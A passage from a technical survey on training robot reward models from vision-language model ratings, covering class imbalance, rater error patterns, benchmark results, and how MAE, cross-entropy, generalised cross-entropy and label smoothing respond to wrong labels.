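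The published descriptions don't make clear whether the experiments used a weighted loss. The paper's text mentions weights, but the loss printed in it has none. On their project page, Luu and colleagues list only two improvements, stratified sampling and a loss meant to tolerate wrong labels. They do specify inverse-frequency weights for the real robot's policy, because the commands to open and close the gripper were imbalanced. Their test removes the stratified sampling and the weights together, so it can't show whether the weights contributed anything.

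### Making examples of the rare grades

Sampling and weighting only change how much each existing example counts in training. Lee and colleagues had robot demonstrations with successes but almost no failures, so they created new examples using two methods that reuse the original videos.

In counterfactual relabelling, the video stays the same and the instruction changes. A VLM first describes a successful episode in detail. A language model then proposes other instructions for which the same video would show a failure or only partial success. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove can be labelled as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

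Negative clipping keeps the instruction of a successful episode but cuts its video at fixed early, middle and late points, which leaves attempts that have barely begun or are only partly complete.

Each new example gets a score from 1 to 5 according to fixed written criteria. A score of 4, for instance, means the result is right except for one minor requirement. A VLM then checks that the instruction makes sense for the video and that the score matches the criteria, and the program discards examples that fail. The final collection has 45,072 scored episodes for training and 6,232 for validation, in addition to the 2,831 in the benchmark described earlier. It also includes episodes from RoboArena, a set of robot trials in which people scored both successful and failed attempts.

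To measure the effect of the new examples, Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM, on different mixtures of data. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, in points on the 1–5 scale, so lower is better. The first row gives the result for the original model, which they tested separately.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
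|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus relabelled instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training on the skewed data made the model worse on the benchmark as a whole, although it improved the results on RoboArena. A likely reason for the overall decline is that every demonstration in the training data had a score of 5, so the model could learn to give a 5 to any video that looked like a demonstration, without checking it against the instruction. This would not work on RoboArena, where the scores varied. Relabelling brought the error roughly back to its level before training, and adding clipping brought it well below that. No run used clipping alone, so its effect without relabelling can't be determined from the table.

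However, the benchmark favours the full mixture, because clipping and relabelling videos produced the failures in both the training set and the test set. People verified the test labels, but the full mixture still included the same kinds of failure as the test. On the natural failures in RoboArena, the extra examples made almost no difference.

Some evidence from live use is more encouraging. Lee and colleagues used a larger reward model, trained on the full mixture, to improve a real robot arm's policy on two tasks. Over 20 trials each, success rose from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer, compared with 75% and 90% when a person provided the rewards. The reward model evidently handled many failures that were not generated by a program. But the experiment did not test a reward model trained without the extra examples, so we can't tell how much they helped.

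An agent in ERL-VLM has the opposite problem, too few successes. Lee and colleagues based relabelling loosely on an older technique that turns failed episodes into successes by changing the goal. That technique might suit ALFRED. In one episode, the agent was supposed to pick up a tomato but picked up a knife, and Gemini rated all eight transitions "bad". If the instruction were changed to "pick up the knife", the last transition would be "good". The technique works only if the reward model receives the instruction as an input, which it does in ALFRED but not in MetaWorld. Luu and colleagues did not try it.

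### When there is nothing to balance

Sampling cannot balance the ratings if a class is empty. If 2% of an agent's segments deserve a "good" rating, a feedback session of 50 queries contains one on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The chance is higher if successes come in streaks, because the buffer may then hold none. Class weights also fail when a class is empty, because the formula would divide by zero.

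If 2% of ratings are "good", the shortage should be brief, since three sessions (150 ratings) give a 95% chance of at least one. But on a hard task, an untrained agent might succeed in only one segment in a thousand. Reaching the same chance would then take about 3,000 ratings. At 50 ratings every 5,000 steps, that is 300,000 steps, almost a third of a MetaWorld run. While every rating is the same, it may be better not to train the reward model at all, because every batch would contain only one class.

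White and colleagues acknowledge that learning from either ratings or preference labels suffers when there are no well-performing segments, and that finding them takes exploration. Several methods try to find or create better-rated segments earlier:

- **Exploring before rating.** Rose and colleagues rewarded the agent for varied behaviour during the first 32,000 steps to gather segments for rating. Luu and colleagues' MetaWorld agents had 9,000 steps of unsupervised pre-training. In ALFRED, human demonstrations served a similar purpose.
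- **Choosing what to rate.** Where ERL-VLM picks segments at random, Kharyal and colleagues take some of theirs from whichever of the 50 most recent trajectories have the highest predicted returns. They call this stratified sampling too, although it decides which segments get a rating, not which ratings go into a batch.
- **Changing the scale.** Kharyal and colleagues also start with finer grades for poor behaviour and merge them into one low grade when better trajectories appear. Early ratings can then differ even if every attempt fails.
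- **Rewarding useful steps.** White and colleagues suggest that raters could deliberately give high ratings to rare situations. The ALFRED prompt does something similar by allowing "average" for critical steps.

A collapsed reward model predicts nearly the same return for every segment, so choosing segments by predicted return is little better than random just when finding good ones matters most. A finer rating scale helps only if the rater can tell one poor attempt from another.

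### Are preference labels balanced?

Luu and colleagues argue that imbalance is less of a problem with preference labels, because comparing two segments naturally balances the labels. This is true of the labels themselves, since the first segment should win about half the time if the program shows each pair in random order, however rare success is. The preference formula also has no class boundaries or rescaling within the batch, so the damage described above has no direct counterpart.

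The agent's behaviour is still skewed, though. If 2% of segments are successes, 96% of random pairs contain two failures and about 4% contain one success and one failure. The budget in ALFRED allowed 75 preference labels per task, so at that rate about three would compare a success with a failure.

The other pairs are useful if the rater can tell which outcome is better. A person or VLM may be able to see that one puck is closer to the hole than another, a difference that two "bad" ratings would miss. If the rater sees no difference, the program either discards the pair, as in RL-VLM-F, or trains on a guess. So preference labels avoid class imbalance, but when success is rare they can still leave the reward model with few useful examples or many unreliable ones.

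## How often a model's ratings are wrong, and in what way

Stratified sampling repeats the few examples rated "good" many times, so it matters whether those ratings are correct. Two raters that are each wrong a fifth of the time can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which segments they get wrong.

### Three kinds of error

Label noise comes down to the probability that a segment x that deserves grade i receives grade j:

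$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\text{rating} = j \mid \text{deserved grade} = i,\ \text{segment} = x)$$

The simplest errors are random flips. The rater errs with the same probability η on every segment, and all the wrong grades are equally likely. With n grades, each wrong grade has probability η/(n − 1). If η is 0.2 and there are three grades, a failed attempt has a 10% chance of an "average" rating and a 10% chance of a "good" one, whatever it looks like.

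In class-dependent noise, the probability of each wrong grade depends on the deserved grade. A strict rater might mark a third of successes "average" but hardly ever grade a failure too high.

With input-dependent noise, error rates also vary with what the segment looks like. A VLM might mistake a gripper resting beside a drawer handle for one that is pulling the drawer open. The reward model sees the same images, so it can learn this mistake as if it were part of the task. It can't learn random flips this way because nothing in the image predicts them, although it may memorise individual wrong ratings.

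### What repeated queries can reveal

Querying the rater several times about the same segment shows only whether its answers vary. Random errors that are independent across queries show up as disagreement, and a majority vote removes many of them. With two possible grades and an 80% chance that each answer is correct, a majority vote over five answers is correct 94% of the time. At five queries per segment, however, a budget of 10,000 queries covers only 2,000 segments.

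This check can miss class-dependent and input-dependent errors. If a strict rater calls every finished task "average", ten queries return the same wrong answer. Even when the answers vary, voting helps only if the right one is the most common. For an image that the rater gets right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right only 32% of the time. Disagreement also doesn't show which grade is correct, so someone has to know the true grade of at least some segments.

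### The consistency test in ERL-VLM

Luu and colleagues noticed that Gemini sometimes gave the same segment different grades even at temperature 0, a setting that should make the model always choose the most likely word. To see how much the ratings varied, they had Gemini rate the images along each of a set of expert trajectories, which show the task being completed, ten times. For the MetaWorld tasks, they compared the ratings with the simulator's record of success and failure. Where the scale had three grades, they counted only "bad" and "good" ratings.

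| Task | Accuracy over ten trials |
|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 90 ± 4.6% |
| Drawer Open | 65 ± 3.8% |
| Soccer | 66.8 ± 3.7% |

On Drawer Open and Soccer, about a third of the counted ratings were wrong, and the low variance between trials only means that another trial would probably contain about as many mistakes. Luu and colleagues infer from the low variance that the inconsistencies are minor and that their noise-tolerant loss can deal with them, but variance measures how much the trials differ rather than how many ratings are wrong.

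Luu and colleagues describe Gemini's ratings as stable, so it must have made mostly the same mistakes in each trial. If it had an independent 35% chance of error on every image in every trial, two trials would disagree on about 45% of the images. The variance in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the mistakes were the same, because independent errors would also make accuracy over 160 images vary by about 3.8 percentage points.

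Some of these mistakes may come from how success is defined. In Drawer Open, the simulator records a success once the drawer passes a certain point, but the prompt only describes the task as opening the drawer. A VLM that rates the drawer as open slightly too early would be wrong on the same images every time, and an agent trained on its ratings could learn to stop just short of the target.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of images. If two thirds of the images in a trajectory show an unfinished task, a rater that always answers "bad" is 67% accurate.

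In Luu and colleagues' ALFRED examples, Gemini also repeatedly answered "good" before the task was complete, although the prompt reserves that rating for a completed task. In one task, the agent had to put a tomato in the fridge, close the door, open it, take the tomato out and close the door again. Gemini answered "good" when the tomato went in, when the door first closed and when the tomato came out. It rated these steps the same way in a second episode. A reward model trained on such ratings could reward an agent for leaving the tomato in the fridge.

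### Repeatability in newer graders

Most later measurements of repeatability are of language models that grade text, many of which give nearly the same scores each time. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B gave 86–90% of samples the same score in all five runs, even at a temperature of 0.7. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in three runs at temperature 0. Two judges in that work agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.627 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

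A model's ratings can be consistent from run to run and still be poor. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked 60 physics essays in a similar order each time, but the correlation with the human ranking never exceeded 0.26 and was sometimes slightly negative.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that setting the temperature to 0 made LLM judges' essay scores more repeatable but no less biased. The temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation in repeated scores, but lowering it from 0.7 to 0 moved each judge's average severity by less than 1% of the scale.

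Some graders are less stable. On MTBench, a set of open-ended questions, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Llama 3.1's agreement with itself over three runs was only 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.507, on the same kind of scale as above. Repeatability depends on both the model and the task, so a result from text grading can't replace a test on the robot images.

### How many grades to offer

Luu and colleagues also tried prompts with two, three or four grades, and trained agents with each version on two tasks. Two grades worked best on Sweep Into and three on Drawer Open, while four gave worse results on both. They attribute this to the tasks, since a puck is either in the hole or not, while a drawer can be partly open.

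Repeated ratings of the Drawer Open trajectory partly support this explanation. With three grades, the ratings were more consistent and generally rose as the drawer opened. With two, Gemini sometimes rated a successful state "bad", and with four it occasionally rated one "bad" or even "very bad". A middle grade suits a half-open drawer, but that doesn't explain why the VLM would give a fully open drawer a low grade when the scale changes. Luu and colleagues suspect that these low grades reflect biases in the VLM.

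The agents' results are harder to interpret because the number of grades also changes the RbRL loss. According to the log-odds formula derived earlier, going from three equal classes to four reduces the typical log-odds between neighbouring grades by 44%. Agents could therefore do worse with four grades even if the ratings were just as accurate.

Luu and colleagues recommend a consistency check when designing prompts for a new task, to help choose the number of grades. Rating 50 images ten times each would take 500 queries, or 5% of the MetaWorld query budget. But a rater that answered "bad" every time would pass this check. Their own check was informative because the simulator showed which states were successes.

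On a real robot, a person would have to grade a sample of images. A sample of 100 would take about seven minutes at the pace of White and colleagues' participants, and would be large enough to estimate an accuracy of 65% to within about nine percentage points. The sample should include plenty of successes, or it will mostly measure how well the model recognises failure.

### Errors on a five-point scale

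The benchmark by Lee and colleagues is broader and more recent than the ERL-VLM test. Each of the 22 models graded videos of whole episodes on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average distance from the correct grade for some of the models, including results on three of the benchmark's datasets. RoboReward 8B is the larger of Lee and colleagues' own reward models and the one they used on the real robot arm.

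| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena | Berkeley RPT | Berkeley MVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.674 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.581 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 1.174 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.395 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 | 1.407 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.919 | 0.817 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.442 | 1.394 |
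| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 | 1.837 | 1.718 |

If all five grades were equally common, a rater that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2, and one that guessed at random would have an error of 1.6. By comparison, the larger models' ratings are informative, while the smallest model's are no better than guesses. The outside models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

These averages don't show how often a rating is wrong. An average error of 0.8 could mean that four ratings in five are off by one grade, or that one in five is off by four grades. The second case would be far worse for an agent, because some complete failures would get top marks.

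The two Berkeley columns are good evidence of input-dependent noise. Both datasets show robot arms handling objects, filmed from the robot's viewpoint, but Gemini 3 Pro did well on the first and badly on the second, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialised for robotics, had almost the same pattern as Gemini 3 Pro. The figures are rough because each dataset contributed fewer than 100 episodes, but they suggest that checking ratings with another developer's model would catch more errors than checking them with a related model.

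GPT-5 mini's high rank may overstate its accuracy, because Lee and colleagues used it to help create and check many of the test examples, and the people who verified the labels could see its reasoning. On RoboArena, where the grades came from human scores, Qwen3-VL 8B did slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on a separate set of human-labelled robot videos, where its result corresponds to an average error of about 1.0 grade. RoboReward 8B had an error of about 0.9 on the same set. Both models did worse than on the earlier benchmark, probably partly because the new examples are harder, though GPT-5 mini may also have had an advantage on the earlier benchmark.

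They also found a way to detect some errors without human labels. GPT-5 mini scored items individually and compared them in pairs, and in about 20% of the pairs in the training data, the item that won the comparison had the lower score. At least one of the two judgements must be wrong in each of these pairs. Wang, Zhan and colleagues point out that a majority vote on the scores can't resolve the conflict, because it doesn't use the comparison.

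Lee and colleagues give examples of large errors in ratings from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one video, the robot failed to grasp a drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed, yet the model gave it 5 out of 5. When the model was prompted to describe the video, its description had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. In another video, the robot opened the drawer but received a 2, and the model's description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. The model also gave a 5 to a video in which a toy monkey was still hanging above the towel where the robot was supposed to put it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial visual evidence.

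Such errors carry over into training. In the real-robot test described earlier, the robot trained with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 succeeded 10% of the time on the monkey task and 45% on the drawer task, far below the results with RoboReward 8B.

### Strict raters, lenient raters and rare successes

Raters also differ in the direction of their errors. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes, and agreed with the human label on 78. It erred toward strictness, rejecting about 17 of the 50 successes but accepting only about 5 of the 50 failures.

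In *VLAW* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B was too lenient when it had to answer yes or no on whether an episode succeeded. Counting an episode as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the number of failures it accepted. Developers can therefore make a rater stricter by raising the threshold instead of retraining it, although this can also reject more real successes.

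Even a strict rater can produce mostly false "good" ratings when success is rare. Suppose a rater with GPT-5's error rates from *OSCAR* grades segments as "good" or "bad":

| | Half the segments are successes | 2% of the segments are successes |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings that are correct | 78% | 90% |
| "Good" ratings that are wrong | 13% | 88% |

Overall accuracy rises in the second column because failures are common and the rater usually labels them correctly. But the small share of failures it rates as good still far outnumbers the real successes. Stratified sampling with equal shares of "good" and "bad" ratings would then fill half of every batch with "good" examples, nearly nine in ten of which were failures.

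This is one reason why accuracy on expert trajectories is a poor guide to accuracy at the start of training, when successes are much rarer. The images also differ, because an untrained agent may leave objects in positions that an expert never would. This could make rating harder, but some early images may be easy to rate, such as those of a drawer that is still closed because the agent hasn't touched it.

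In the closest direct comparison, from *Large Reward Models* (2026), a fixed reward model agreed with the simulator on the direction of progress about equally often for an earlier policy (85.2%) and a refined one (85.5%). However, the earlier policy had already been through supervised training, so the result is weak evidence about an agent trained from scratch.

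## How different losses respond to wrong labels

Better prompts and repeated queries can reduce the number of wrong ratings, but some will still reach the reward model. How far each one moves the network depends on the loss. Plain RbRL uses cross-entropy loss, which ERL-VLM replaces with MAE loss. Luu and colleagues justify the change with a theorem about wrong labels in ordinary classifiers. RbRL computes its class probabilities in an unusual way, so this section covers ordinary classifiers first.

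### One wrong label under two losses

The MAE loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted class probabilities and the label, which is 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. Let p be the predicted probability of the assigned class. That class contributes 1 − p. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p, so together they contribute the same amount again:

$$L_{\text{MAE}} = 2(1 - p), \qquad L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p$$

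The gradient of a loss determines the direction and size of the network's update. The two gradients differ only by a factor:

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{MAE}} = -2\,\nabla p = 2p \times \nabla L_{\text{CE}}$$

The gradients of both losses therefore point in the same direction on any single example, but the MAE gradient is smaller when the model gives the assigned label a low probability.

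Suppose a VLM rates an image of a closed drawer "good", and the classifier already gives "bad" a probability of 95%, "average" 3% and "good" 2%. In a standard classifier, each class has a raw score that the network converts into a probability. The loss pushes up the score of the assigned class with a strength of 1 − p for cross-entropy and 2p(1 − p) for MAE:

| Probability of the assigned label | Cross-entropy loss | MAE loss | Cross-entropy push | MAE push |
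|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (the wrong "good") | 3.91 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 (a correct "bad") | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With cross-entropy, the wrong rating affects the training update about 20 times as strongly as a correct "bad" rating on a similar image, but with MAE it has less than half the effect of the correct rating.

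Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, describe the factor 1/p in cross-entropy as an implicit weighting towards difficult examples. This weighting helps when the labels are correct. Neither cross-entropy nor MAE distinguishes a wrong rating from a correct one the network hasn't learned yet, because p is low in both cases. If the drawer had been open, the "good" rating would have been correct, and MAE would have discounted it just as heavily.

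### Why a constant sum gives protection

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the theorem that Luu and colleagues cite. It applies to symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if, for any prediction f(x), adding up its values over all n possible labels always gives the same constant C:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x), i) = C$$

The MAE loss meets this condition, because the probabilities add up to one:

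$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2(1 - p_i) = 2n - 2 = 2(n - 1)$$

With three grades, the sum is always 4. The cross-entropy sum is 3.30 if the classifier gives each grade a probability of one third, but 9.23 if it gives one grade 98% and the others 1% each.

The proof is short. Let R(f) be the average loss of a classifier f on correct labels. Under uniform noise (the random flips described earlier), each wrong label has probability η/(n − 1). Symmetry means that the losses on the wrong labels add up to C minus the loss on the correct one. The average loss on noisy labels is therefore

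$$R^{\eta}(f) = (1-\eta)R(f) + \frac{\eta}{n-1}\bigl(C - R(f)\bigr) = \frac{C\eta}{n-1} + \left(1 - \frac{n\eta}{n-1}\right)R(f)$$

The first term is the same for every classifier. If η is below 1 − 1/n, the factor in front of R(f) is positive, so the classifier with the lowest loss on correct labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. For the MAE loss with three grades and 20% noise, the noisy loss is 0.4 plus 0.7 times the clean loss. When η equals 1 − 1/n, which is two thirds for three grades, every rating is equally likely regardless of the segment's correct grade, so the ratings carry no information.

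The theorem doesn't imply that cross-entropy must fail. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a classifier trained with cross-entropy under 20% uniform noise would give a failed attempt probabilities of 80% for "bad" and 10% each for "average" and "good", so "bad" would still rank first. Problems arise when data is limited, because a large network can memorise individual wrong labels.

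A network that memorises every label, including the wrong ones, can bring its MAE training loss to zero too. Ghosh and colleagues extend their result to finite data only for classifiers of limited complexity. Their bound on the extra error also grows with the noise. With three grades, it is 1.4 times as large at 20% noise as without noise, and four times as large at 50%. In a large network, MAE's practical protection probably comes from its small gradients on implausible labels, which make the network slow to memorise them.

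Ghosh and colleagues tested this by corrupting the training labels of six datasets and measuring accuracy on clean test data, averaged over six runs. Three of the datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories) and RCV1 (news articles on 50 topics):

| Dataset | Loss | No noise | 30% uniform | 60% uniform | Class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
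| MNIST | MAE | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| RCV1 | Cross-entropy | 91.3% | 87.4% | 79.1% | 74.2% |
| RCV1 | MAE | 87.3% | 86.9% | 86.4% | 85.9% |

The MAE loss held up much better on all three, but on CIFAR-10 it still lost about 25 points at 60% noise, a rate the theorem covers. The best possible classifier may be the same with noisy labels, but training on a limited number of them doesn't necessarily find it.

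### Errors that favour particular grades or images

For class-dependent noise, Ghosh and colleagues need stricter conditions. Each wrong grade must be less likely than the correct one, for every deserved grade:

$$T_{ij} < T_{ii} \quad \text{for all } j \neq i$$

A strict rater who marks a third of successes "average" and the rest "good" meets this condition, but one who marks most successes "average" does not. The loss for any single label must also lie between 0 and C/(n − 1). The MAE loss meets this requirement because it ranges from 0 to 2. Finally, some classifier must reach zero loss on the correct labels, which for the MAE loss means giving the correct grade a probability of 100% every time. Ghosh and colleagues call this last condition restrictive, but cite their class-dependent results as evidence that the loss can work without it.

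They also cover one form of input-dependent noise. The error rate may vary from image to image if it stays below 1 − 1/n on every image, all wrong grades are equally likely, and some classifier reaches zero loss on the correct labels. If the lowest possible clean loss is ρ instead of zero, the classifier that best fits the noisy labels has a clean loss of at most

$$\frac{\rho}{1 - \dfrac{n\,\eta_{\max}}{n-1}}$$

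where η_max is the highest error rate on any image.

VLM mistakes often don't meet these conditions. In the ALFRED example from the previous section, Gemini twice answered "good" as soon as the tomato was in the fridge. If it makes this mistake nearly every time, almost all ratings of such images are wrong in the same way. A reward model then minimizes either cross-entropy or MAE by learning the mistake. No loss that depends only on the ratings can prevent this, because a consistent mistake produces the same training data as a correct "good" rating would.

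### What noise tolerance costs

The MAE loss can be slow to fit even clean data. Zhang and Sabuncu trained the same kind of network with cross-entropy and with MAE on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, without adding any noise. The network reached a test accuracy of 39.92% after seven passes through the data with cross-entropy, but no higher than 38.29% in 2,000 passes with MAE.

The factor 2p suggests why. At the start of training with 100 classes, the correct label has about 1% probability, so the MAE gradient is only 2% of the cross-entropy gradient. With three grades it is 67%, so a reward model trained on ratings should learn much faster at the start. Slow fitting may also explain why MAE was four points worse than cross-entropy on clean RCV1 data, which has 50 classes.

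The MAE loss also drives predictions to the most common label instead of matching the frequencies of the labels. Suppose a rater calls 60% of a group of nearly identical images "bad" and 40% "good". Cross-entropy is lowest if the model predicts 60% and 40%. If f_i is the share of ratings in class i, the average MAE loss is

$$2 - 2\sum_{i} f_i\, p_i$$

which is lowest when the whole probability goes to the class with the largest share. The model should therefore predict "bad" with 100% probability. Ghosh and colleagues state in a passage on calibration that the MAE loss is lowest when the predictions equal the frequencies, but this is true only if the training target is the set of frequencies itself. Reward models train on individual ratings.

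If the "good" ratings are mistakes, the MAE result is better. But if the images show a nearly open drawer, the split in the ratings contains information about progress. A model trained with MAE would treat these images like images with 90% "bad" ratings, and the agent would lose a signal that it was getting closer.

### Losses between cross-entropy and MAE

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise called generalised cross-entropy:

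$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \leq 1$$

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the MAE loss. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times p^q, so a larger q gives less weight to labels with low predicted probability. With q = 0.7, the wrong "good" rating in the drawer example produces a gradient about 1.3 times as large as the correct "bad" rating does, compared with 20 times for cross-entropy and 0.4 times for MAE.

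The compromise loss is not exactly symmetric. With three grades and q = 0.7, its sum over all labels ranges from 2.30 to 2.86. Zhang and Sabuncu show that this bounded range limits how much uniform noise can change which classifier is best. At 20% noise, the classifier that minimizes the loss on noisy labels has a loss on clean labels at most 0.08 above the minimum, where the largest possible loss is 1.43. This limit shrinks to zero as q approaches 1.

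They also proposed a truncated version that ignores any label to which the network assigns a probability below a threshold of 0.5. Early in training, few labels reach this threshold, so discarding the rest would leave little data. Training therefore alternates between updating the network and deciding which examples to keep.

*A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) reviews several later losses built on the same ideas. One approach makes a loss symmetric by dividing it by its sum over all possible labels. Another takes a weighted average of cross-entropy and MAE, so that implausible labels keep some influence and the network doesn't underfit. Asymmetric losses can tolerate more general noise as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones.

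*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for turning a multi-class loss into a symmetric one. Applying the method to generalised cross-entropy produces a family of losses that runs from MAE to the multi-class unhinged loss. According to the paper, the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike, apart from trivial cases and losses that increase with the score of the assigned class. Convexity makes a loss easier to minimise, though using a deep network complicates this. The paper reports promising results on uniform, class-dependent and naturally occurring noise.

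### Why the choice matters less in RbRL when k is small

In an ordinary classifier, p can take any value between 0 and 1. In RbRL, p depends on the return, the class boundaries and k. With k = 1 and three classes of equal width, the probabilities of "bad" and "good" range from 0.22 to 0.43, while the probability of "average" stays between 0.35 and 0.36 across the whole scale.

The factor 2p therefore ranges only from 0.44 to 0.86, so the MAE loss changes the relative influence of two ratings by at most a factor of two. Unequal classes widen the range somewhat, but with k = 1, p stays between about 0.16 and 0.58 wherever the boundaries are placed, so the change is always less than a factor of four.

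Take two segments rated "bad", one at the bottom of the scale, where the rating is correct, and one at the top, where it is wrong. The slope of each loss shows how hard the rating pushes the return down:

| k | Cross-entropy, correct | Cross-entropy, wrong | MAE, correct | MAE, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 12.7 | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 40.0 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |

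With k = 30, the wrong rating either dominates training or has almost no influence, depending on the loss. With k = 1, the wrong rating has 1.5 times as much influence as the correct one under cross-entropy and 0.8 times as much under MAE.

The same holds for groups of images with mixed ratings, if the boundaries stay fixed. With k = 30, cross-entropy is lowest when images with 90% "bad" and 10% "good" ratings have a return of 0.26 and images with a 60–40 split have a return of 0.40. The MAE loss is lowest when both groups have a return of 0. With k = 1, cross-entropy is also lowest with the first group at 0, and with the second at only about 0.03. A small k therefore reduces both the benefit and the drawback of the MAE loss.

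Cross-entropy nearly meets the symmetry condition when k is 1. With three equal classes, its sum over the possible grades varies only from 3.30 to 3.41, compared with 6.9 to 26.7 when k is 30. If a loss's protection against wrong labels comes from symmetry, cross-entropy with k = 1 already has most of it.

### Does noise tolerance explain the benefit?

Luu and colleagues report that the MAE loss gave the largest single improvement over plain RbRL, and they attribute that improvement to the loss's tolerance of noise. If their experiments used k = 1, as the published formula implies, these calculations make it unlikely that noise tolerance is the whole explanation.

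The experiments may have used a larger k. With k = 10 or more, discounting wrong ratings could explain a large improvement. The paper's lists of training settings don't give k. Luu and colleagues built their MetaWorld training on code by White and colleagues, whose paper doesn't state the k used in its experiments either. The value in the code that produced the results would largely settle the question.

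A smaller overall gradient is a weaker explanation. The factor 2p averages about two thirds in this setting, but the reward models train with the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels any constant change in gradient size. Chance may also have contributed, since each result comes from only three runs.

Luu and colleagues also tried the MAE loss with preference labels in RL-VLM-F and saw only a slight improvement. RL-VLM-F's reward model limits each image's reward to between −1 and 1, so the predicted probability of a preference can range from 0.12 to 0.88. This lets the MAE loss discount wrong labels more than it can in RbRL with k = 1, yet it helped less. Luu and colleagues conclude that ambiguous comparisons limited RL-VLM-F more than noisy labels did.

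The theorem does not fit RbRL exactly for any value of k. The proof assumes that the model's predictions stay the same when the labels change, but in RbRL, wrong ratings change the number of ratings in each class, which moves the class boundaries. Suppose the correct rating is "bad" for 90% of segments, "average" for 5%, and "good" for 5%. With 20% uniform noise, only 73% of the ratings are "bad". If the returns are evenly spaced, the upper boundary of the "bad" class falls from 0.90 to 0.73, and the predicted probabilities change for every segment.

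The conditions for other kinds of noise fail more clearly when k is small. They require zero loss on correct labels, but with k = 1 and three equal classes, the MAE loss can't fall below 1.14. The weaker bound for input-dependent noise doesn't help, because with a maximum error rate of 35% it guarantees only that the loss is below 2.4, and the MAE loss can never exceed 2.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy and changes the label. Instead of giving the assigned grade the full weight of 1, it spreads a small share r evenly over all n grades:

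$$y_{\text{smooth}} = (1 - r)\, y + \frac{r}{n}\,(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$$

Luu and colleagues tested this with three grades and r = 0.1, a value from earlier work on preference labels. A "good" rating becomes 3.3% "bad", 3.3% "average" and 93.3% "good". Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network gives "good" a probability of 93.3%, which discourages it from becoming certain about any rating.

The right r depends on how often the rater is wrong. The smoothed label has the same form as the ratings from a rater with uniform noise, and the two match when

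$$r = \frac{n\,\eta}{n - 1}$$

With three grades, r = 0.1 corresponds to an error rate of 6.7%. If 35% of the ratings were wrong at random, r would have to be 0.525. If r is too small, the model becomes overconfident in wrong ratings, and if r is too large, it becomes underconfident in correct ones. The MAE loss has no parameter like r to set.

Luu and colleagues found label smoothing ineffective on Drawer Open. They suggest that a VLM's error rate is hard to estimate, especially when ratings have several grades. A single rate r also can't describe a rater that often underrates successes but rates failures accurately.

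Even with a good estimate, smoothing barely weakens the effect of an implausible label. In the closed-drawer example, the push from the wrong "good" rating falls only from 0.98 to 0.91. Smoothing also cannot undo the noise already in the ratings. If a rater rates 80% of a group of failures "bad" and the rest something else, smoothing makes the average training label even less clearly "bad".

Another method puts the error rates into the predictions instead. It multiplies the model's probabilities for the deserved grades by the rater's error matrix T, which gives a probability for each rating the rater might produce, and computes cross-entropy from those:

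$$L = -\log \sum_{i} p_i\, T_{ij}$$

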